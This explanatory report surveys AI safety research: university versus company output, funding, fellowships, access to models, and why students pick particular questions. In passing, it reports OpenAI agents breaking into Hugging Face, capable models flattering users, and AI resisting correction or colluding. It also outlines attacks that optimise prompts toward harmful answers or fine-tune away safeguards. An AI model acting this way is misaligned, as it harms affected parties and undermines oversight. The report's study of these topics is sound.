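Strauss and colleagues compared the organisations closest to the frontier. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). They used keywords and an AI model to identify 1,178 of these papers as safety and reliability research.

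Each institution received credit for a joint paper in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. On this basis, the universities produced 438 safety papers and the companies 255. Safety made up 12 percent of the universities' generative AI papers and about 17 percent of the companies'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

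The companies' higher share doesn't show that they put more of their effort into safety, because they keep much of their capability research secret. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify the titles of publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety's share appeared to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. The analysis has the same problem, since, as one commenter pointed out, these companies rarely publish work that improves frontier models. It also missed posts that Anthropic publishes only on its separate alignment site.

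The mix of countries is changing too. According to ETO, the number of safety articles with American authors grew 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, while the number with Chinese authors grew 365 percent. Stanford HAI reports that American papers fell from 788 to 394 between 2024 and 2025, while Chinese papers rose from 322 to 812. A swing this large in one year could partly reflect a change in how papers were assigned to countries. Still, a comparison of American universities and companies leaves out a large and growing part of the field.

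### Whether universities study what companies neglect

One view is that universities study the questions companies have little reason to fund, such as independent evaluation and harms that appear after release. For example, a company that shows its own chatbot is addictive may help people who want to sue it. The idea that academics should seek out such questions predates ChatGPT. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) describes a debate at a leading AI conference that year on whether academics should focus on problems of no immediate interest to industry.

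Strauss and colleagues provide the best test of this view. They searched all the generative AI papers for keywords related to high-risk uses and harms. The table gives their counts and the share of each group's generative AI papers.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
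| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Universities give a clearly larger share of their papers to medicine and misinformation than companies do. Companies give a larger share to factual and coding errors, which make their products less useful. The shares for persuasion and audits are about equal. Together, these topics account for only 6 percent of university papers and 4 percent of company papers.

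Even the lead in medicine is partly misleading. Only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the finance papers were safety research. Many of the rest presumably try to make AI useful to doctors or banks and have little to do with harm.

The evidence on independent evaluation also gives this view little support. The six universities together published about three papers a year on audits and disclosure. They published many more on testing models in general, but most testing by both universities and companies seems to concern models before release.

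Bias is the best example of universities studying what companies neglect. Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics still give it serious attention, while companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release. In the peer-reviewed version, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) attribute companies' declining interest in such problems to both commercial pressure and concern about existential risk. They use the same 1,178 papers, so this version doesn't add independent evidence.

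All six universities are also leading AI centres with many connections to companies. Less prominent universities may do more of the neglected work.

### Whether universities follow companies

The opposing view is that universities mostly take up the topics companies have made popular and lack the access to study what matters most in frontier models. One can test this by comparing company papers with the papers accepted at the main conferences.

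Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. These can be compared with the 2,328 conference papers in the narrow count. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of the conference papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so together the three companies had authors on at most about a tenth. Other companies contributed too, but academics probably wrote most of the conference papers.

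| Topic | Three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | Conferences, 2019–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on human feedback, and overseeing capable models | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0% | 2% |
| Models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study | 1% | 0.2% |
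| Limiting the harm an untrusted model can do | 0% | 0.4% |

The largest topics are the same in the conference papers and the company study, but the categories don't match exactly. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, makes up another 12 percent of the conference papers and has no category of its own in the company study.

Delaney and colleagues also predicted in 2024 that companies would have little incentive to study interactions between AI systems, models deliberately trained to misbehave, or safety by design, which means building systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs. The conference papers suggest that universities do not fill these gaps well. Only 45 were about interactions between AI systems and five were about models trained to misbehave, while safety by design had no category of its own.

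This is good evidence that universities don't automatically study the safety questions that companies leave out, but the conference count misses work that appears only in preprints, workshops or reports. Tests for dangerous capabilities often appear in company reports, so their low share at conferences may understate how much of this testing is done.

Universities and companies may study similar topics because both are reacting to the same new models, rather than because universities are following companies. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models and readily produces papers. Universities can also influence companies, as when Meta adopted Stanford's direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train models on people's preferences.

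University researchers also had their own priorities in older work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, such as how to keep an image classifier accurate when some of its training labels are wrong. The second largest dealt with monitoring AI systems, including understanding how they reach decisions. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system resisting correction, and included the few papers on existential risk.

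"Robust" was one of three safety-related terms used in the review's search, so the large number of papers on noise isn't surprising. The review also left out most preprints, where much of the newest work appears. But it does suggest that academics have long studied safety problems that had little to do with frontier companies.

### What outsiders can't see

The case that universities lack access is strongest for research on harms that occur after a model is released. Strauss and colleagues list information that companies have and outsiders generally lack: records of how people use a model, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust the model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests.

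To study whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it, a university could recruit a few hundred volunteers and follow them for some months, while the company that runs it could compare millions of real users, including people who would never volunteer for a study. None of the papers that Strauss and colleagues found on AI's influence on behaviour dealt with addiction or emotional relationships, although families had already sued one chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

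Companies also became less open in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40, with major gaps in what they disclosed about effects after release. The companies therefore hold the data on the harms they have the least reason to publicise, and universities may be unable to study those harms even if they want to.

Strauss and colleagues propose different levels of access to usage data. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would get more, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies and researchers would also need some legal protection, since usage records could be used as evidence in lawsuits.

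For now, one way to get access is to work with company researchers. But Magnur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, found that university and company researchers write AI preprints together much less often than they would if they chose co-authors at random.

A few people seem to provide much of the connection between safety researchers. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped collaboration among the 1,815 people who wrote 200 prominent safety papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more of these papers than any other institution but collaborated less widely than the elite universities. People affiliated with more than one institution made up less than a tenth of the total, but over 60 percent of the quarter who did most to link others. The papers were chosen by hand, and universities may look more central than they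 are because students on outside fellowships often list their university.

### Ethics and safety as separate communities

Whether universities seem to fill gaps or follow companies also depends on which academics one looks at. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. About 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same category.

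The separation may be less complete than that figure suggests. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 51 percent had a record that mixed safety and ethics. But Roytburg and Miller classified papers by keyword, so a single ethics term in a safety paper could put its author in the mixed group.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers often study the same problem for different reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Both groups worry about models nobody can understand. An ethics researcher might ask whether someone refused a loan gets a useful explanation, while a safety researcher might ask whether engineers can detect and change what a model is doing internally.

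Ethics researchers and safety researchers each worked on topics that the other group rarely studied. Ethics researchers studied the environmental harms of AI and its use to manage workers, and safety researchers studied AI systems that collude or improve themselves. If a department hires most of its new AI professors from one group, their safety research will probably cover only some of these topics, even if it hires many of them.

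### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Even a correct count of safety papers may include work that mainly makes models more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024) by checking whether generally more capable models also score higher on safety tests. If they do, a company can raise its safety scores just by training a larger model.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. To calculate it, they standardized the models' results on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then found the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. The score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the test results.

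They then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on a safety test. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are opposite. With five models, swapping the bottom two gives 0.9. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
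| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on overseeing capable models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
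| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling in missing facts with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour, so the negative figures mean that more capable models tended to do worse. These models showed more knowledge of ethics but were also more likely to flatter their users. The correlation also depends on the exact test. A version of BBQ whose questions contain all the necessary facts had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, because it mostly measures reading comprehension.

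A university paper could make a model safer without making it more capable, even if it used a test that correlates highly with capabilities, such as those at the top of the table. For example, the Brier score, which measures whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, closely follows accuracy across different models. But Ren and colleagues accept that it can still be useful for comparing two ways of improving a single model's confidence estimates. The results also come from models available by mid-2024, and newer ones could behave differently.

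Still, the finding matters for assessing what universities contribute. Alignment training and the oversight of capable models account for 621 of the 2,328 conference papers in the narrow count. Excluding them all as possible capability research would lower safety's share of accepted papers since 2019 from 4.2 to 3.1 percent. That would be too strict, since some of this work surely makes models safer. But the narrow count includes these papers while excluding research on bias, most of which is done by universities and whose main tests are among the least related to capability.

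## What leads students to choose one safety question over another

A doctoral student's choice of safety question probably depends most on the adviser and on which models and data the student can get. Grants and job prospects also matter, mainly because they make some feasible topics more attractive than others. The evidence for this ranking is indirect. Funders publish how much they give and for what, and fellowships publish how many people they accept, but these figures don't show what the same students would have studied otherwise.

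### Advisers, courses and student groups

An adviser can choose the research topic before the student arrives. In jobRxiv's *Funded PhDs in multi-agent AI safety, security, and privacy*, Guy Zyskind of the University of Miami advertises PhD positions for 2027 in a lab that studies how AI agents interact with other agents. A student who would rather study the internals of a single model would need to find a different lab.

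Students can have trouble finding an adviser who works on safety. The Taulbee Survey puts AI and machine learning in one category, so it doesn't show how many departments have a professor who works mainly on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, keeps a directory that applicants for its fellowships can use to find a mentor. Professors who join can get funding for students who work on existential safety, so the directory probably leads students towards that topic more than towards bias or privacy.

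A willing professor may also not know which problems are worth a student's time. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* describes a survey from early 2021 in which academics worried less about funding than people in industry did, and were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and ideas for problems. The survey predates most of today's safety programmes and covered only people already interested in the subject.

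Courses could help, but counts of new AI degrees don't show how much safety those degrees teach. Student AI safety groups are easier to count. In 2025 Kairos, a nonprofit that supports these groups, took over the funding of their organisers from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. That autumn Kairos supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries, though some universities have groups that it doesn't fund. For comparison, the Taulbee Survey invites 226 departments and schools in the United States and Canada alone.

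*Help us launch AI safety university groups* cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, who named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. This probably overstates the groups' effect, because the survey reached only people who had entered the field, and those most likely to join a safety group may have been heading into it already.

### What a student can finish in a year

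Safety projects can produce papers quickly. MATS is a 12-week fellowship that pairs people new to safety research with experienced mentors, and some fellows continue for several more months. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 75 percent of one group that continued published their results in some form, and conferences accepted 57 percent of those publications, which means about 43 percent of the group had a conference paper. Most doctoral students get less help than these fellows did, so the figure is better evidence that quick projects exist than that a typical student will succeed with one.

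Some questions take longer to answer. A student might ask whether programmers get worse at spotting an AI assistant's mistakes after relying on it for a year. The student would have to design the tests, recruit programmers and wait a year, and by then the assistant's developer might have replaced it twice. Reviewers could reasonably ask whether the result still applied.

Students probably avoid safety questions that are hard to get papers from because they need to publish. The popularity of interpretability, which readily produces papers, fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that many students think interpretability is important.

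### Why access favours some questions

Most interpretability research outside companies requires an open-weight model. Suppose a student wants to know whether a model that lies has some internal sign that its statement is false. The student gets the model to produce true and false statements, records the values in each layer of the network, and uses a simple statistical program to look for a pattern that separates the two. The student then changes those values while the model is running and checks whether it lies more or less often, which is better evidence than the pattern alone. With a closed model, the student sees only the answers and can't record or change the internal values.

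Access to a model's parameters also helps students study robustness. They can calculate which small change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, make that change and repeat. They can also retrain the model slightly to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. Attacking a closed model involves more guesswork, and the company can change the model during the study.

Small open-weight models fit on ordinary university equipment. At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 takes up 16 gigabytes, so it fits on a single A100 chip. The 405-billion-parameter version takes up 810 gigabytes and needs at least 11 of the larger, 80-gigabyte A100s, which is more than a typical university project has. Storing each parameter less precisely saves memory but may alter the behaviour the student wants to study.

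Some organisations lend or donate computing power for this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers safety researchers free use of 80 A100 GPUs. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. One suggested topic is whether training can improve a model's ability to defend computers more than its ability to attack them. The company had just released its own open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

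Donated chips don't help students answer questions about how companies train their models. To find out which stage of training made a model flatter its users, a student would need copies of the model saved at each stage, along with the training data. Companies rarely release these for frontier models.

Internal deployment, in which a company uses its own AI systems for its own work, is even harder to study. A researcher would need the company's records of what its agents did and how its staff responded. OpenAI did bring in two outside organisations after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that one was Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant. Doctoral students have no comparable way to get access.

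The best evidence that access to models changes what people study is the growth in research on the language model BERT after Google released it. That research wasn't specifically about safety, but safety researchers face the same restrictions on access.

### Grants and the topics they name

Most computing research in the United States depends on general funders such as the National Science Foundation, so many students need a topic that fits an ordinary computer science grant. Safety grants mainly affect the choices of students in the groups that receive them.

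Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gave $400 million in 2025, nearly three quarters of the total from the funders listed, and will give $1 billion in 2026. These figures are partly guesses and cover policy work and nonprofits as well as universities. Its technical safety team granted more than $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Grants to professors can be fairly modest. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes one of $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer and more reliable.

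Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, which favours professors it already knows about. It also holds open calls, including one in 2025 for roughly $40 million, according to Longterm Wiki. Details of the other programmes in the table come from *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute; My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*; Schmidt Sciences; the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*; and *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

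| Programme | Size | Stated topics or examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy's technical safety call, 2025 | About $40 million in total | 21 research areas |
| Alignment Project, UK AISI and partners, 2025 | £27 million in total | Alignment, including work from mathematics, economics and cognitive science |
| Challenge Fund, UK AISI, 2025 | £5 million in total | Safeguards, control, alignment, society's resilience to AI |
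| Science of Trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Up to $1 million, or from $1 million to over $5 million, per project | Predicting misalignment, better tests, overseeing systems more capable than people, interacting systems |
| Multi-agent call, Cooperative AI Foundation and others, 2026 | Up to $1 million per project | Safety of interacting systems |
| AI Safety Fund, AI companies and philanthropists, since 2023 | Over $10 million in total | Agents' hacking abilities, how language models regulate one another |

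The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects, with an average grant of about £450,000. In one project, the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the results of training more predictable. In another, economists at Yale and MIT are studying what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget. Safety funding can therefore reach students outside computer science, where a department's AI share has no effect.

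Several funding programmes list interactions between AI systems as a topic, one that was rare in the narrow conference count. This makes it possible to test whether funding changes what researchers study. If it does, the topic's share of safety papers should rise noticeably by about 2028, as the groups that won grants in 2026 publish their results. A rise could have other causes, since companies are releasing more agents, but a flat share would suggest that the calls had little effect.

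Funders can also influence how students study a topic. Schmidt Sciences warns that proposals for new tests usually fail if they don't argue convincingly that the test measures what it is supposed to. This warning should discourage safety tests that mostly measure general capability.

Grants are much shorter than a doctorate. The Schmidt Sciences grants run for one to three years and the multi-agent grants for one or two, so a student who starts on a safety grant will probably need other funding before finishing. Funders also start and stop programmes. UK AISI first promised another round of the Alignment Project for the following summer, but it now writes in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

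Some awards require students to work on a particular topic. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* gives students $7,000 a year for conferences and computing. They can apply to renew it each year, but only if their research stays on cooperation between AI systems. Since the fellowship doesn't cover tuition or living costs, few students would choose a topic just to get it, though some might avoid switching topics so they can renew.

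AI companies pay for some university safety research. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports another commitment in November 2026. The researchers who receive that money control their own conclusions and publish negative findings. The pledge is a small example of a company funding research on harms its products might cause after release, a subject that is uncommon in the company's own publications.

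Much of the philanthropic money also depends on AI companies doing well. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings. Stan worries that funding for independent scrutiny will rise and fall with the value of the companies under scrutiny. A student who began a safety doctorate during a boom could lose funding in a slump, even if the safety problem was just as urgent.

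### Fellowships and later jobs

Fellowships let students work on safety when nobody in their department does. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* describes a fellowship with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and mentors from frontier developers, nonprofits and government. SPAR, a part-time remote programme run by Kairos, is easier to combine with a doctorate. It had 309 participants on 80 projects in autumn 2025.

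Mentors usually propose the topics in AI safety fellowships. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg compares each advertised project to a bet, because it commits a mentor's time to training someone in one kind of research. Fellows choose among these projects, so mentors' interests limit what they can study, much as an adviser's interests limit a student's choices.

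About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and around 120 received offers. The tracks were empirical research, theory, technical governance, policy and strategy, and compute infrastructure. For the empirical track, MATS weighted applicants' research skills at 50 percent, technical skills at 35 percent and soft skills at 15 percent. It reduced the research score by 15 percent if an applicant's experience was in a neighbouring area and by 40 percent if it was in a distant one.

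Under the formula, an applicant rated eight out of ten on every criterion would score 8.0 with directly relevant experience but 6.4 with experience in a distant field. A doctoral student who might later want to enter safety research therefore has a reason to choose a related topic early. Many students may not know about the formula, though, or may not change their plans because of it.

MATS says that 80 percent of its alumni who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security. But the programme selects people who already want such jobs, so the figure doesn't show how many it persuaded. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed an offer would be more informative, for the same reason that the study of borderline conference papers was.

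A fellowship doesn't guarantee a job at a frontier company. Most of the MATS fellows in the 2024 retrospective wanted such a job, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one of these companies and did. Twenty-two percent of the fellows were doing a doctorate. A company's own fellowship may be a better route, and Longterm Wiki reports that Anthropic hired over 40 percent of its fellows.

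Companies also recruit advisers. In late 2026 Anthropic invited professors in quantitative fields to apply for placements of six weeks to six months, at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It sought applicants who wanted to move into AI research full-time, and didn't require a background in machine learning. Some may bring what they learn back to a university, but if they stay in industry, their students will need new advisers.

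### How the forces combine for one student

Suppose Ruth, an invented second-year doctoral student, is choosing between two questions. She could look for internal signs of lying in an open-weight model, or study whether employees at AI companies notice when the agents they supervise break rules. She thinks the question about supervision is more important. She guesses the chance of meeting each condition for a successful project, assuming she has met the ones above it:

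| Condition | Signs of lying | Supervision in companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her adviser agrees | 90% | 50% |
| She gets the model or data | 100% | 10% |
| Somebody pays for the work | 60% | 60% |
| She has a publishable result within a year | 60% | 40% |
| All four | 32% | 1.2% |

Ruth would prefer the supervision question only if she thought it 27 times as valuable as the other. More money for safety research in general wouldn't change her choice, because it would raise both chances in the same proportion. But if companies gave her the data, the chance for the supervision project would rise to 12 percent, and she might choose it if she thought it three times as valuable.

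Access looks decisive here because the invented figures set it so low for one project. A different adviser could matter just as much. One who refused to supervise interpretability work would rule out the easier project too, and she might end up working on ways to make models run faster.

### Whether a larger AI share brings more students to safety

A department whose AI share grows will probably gain students working on safety, but it will gain many more who work on capabilities and applications. For example, a department with 100 doctoral students might see its AI share rise from 30 to 40 percent. If 8 percent of AI students work on safety, which is roughly safety's share of papers at leading conferences, the number of safety students rises from 2.4 to 3.2. About nine of the ten additional AI students work on something else. The number of safety students would fall only if safety's share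 of AI students dropped below 6 percent.

The main uncertainty is whether the share of AI doctorates that focus on safety changes as a department takes on more AI students. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* shows that Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, all well known for AI, are among the universities that publish the most on safety, but they also publish a lot of AI research of every kind. A fair comparison would divide each department's safety doctorates by its AI doctorates and check whether the result rises or falls with AI's share of the department. Neither ETO's totals nor the Taulbee Survey is enough to make that comparison.

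Comparisons over time help only slightly more. As AI's share of doctorates and advertised positions grew, safety's share of AI papers either rose steeply or stayed about the same, depending on the definition. This counts against the idea that growth in AI squeezes out safety. However, the papers come from companies and from universities around the world, and safety funding grew over the same years. Students may also have become more worried about AI after trying ChatGPT, whatever their departments did.

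A larger AI group could encourage safety research by making it easier for students to find an adviser. If each AI professor independently has an 8 percent chance of working on safety, a department with three AI professors has a 22 percent chance of employing at least one who does, and a department with six has a 39 percent chance. Once a department has one or two safety professors, adding another does less to help students find a suitable adviser.

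A larger group could also draw safety-minded students into capability research, since more of their classmates and professors would be doing it and the jobs pay well. According to the bulletin, even Schmidt Sciences' wider AI funding leans towards beneficial uses and faster progress in capabilities. People already trained in safety sometimes move into capability research too. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, from 2024, lists three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, two of them on Anthropic's pretraining team. One of those two also described the work as alignment, and three people are too few to show a trend.

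Lack of interest doesn't seem to be the main limit on safety research at present. The Alignment Project funded about one application in 13. MATS made offers to about one applicant in 18, and to one in five of the roughly 600 who reached its final stage. Many unsuccessful applicants were presumably unsuitable or found a place elsewhere, but some could probably have done useful safety research with an adviser and funding. If so, a department would do more for safety by hiring a professor who supervises safety research than by admitting more of the same kind of AI students.

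Researchers could test this by comparing departments whose chosen safety candidate accepted the job with similar departments whose candidate turned it down, then counting the safety dissertations at each over the next six or seven years.
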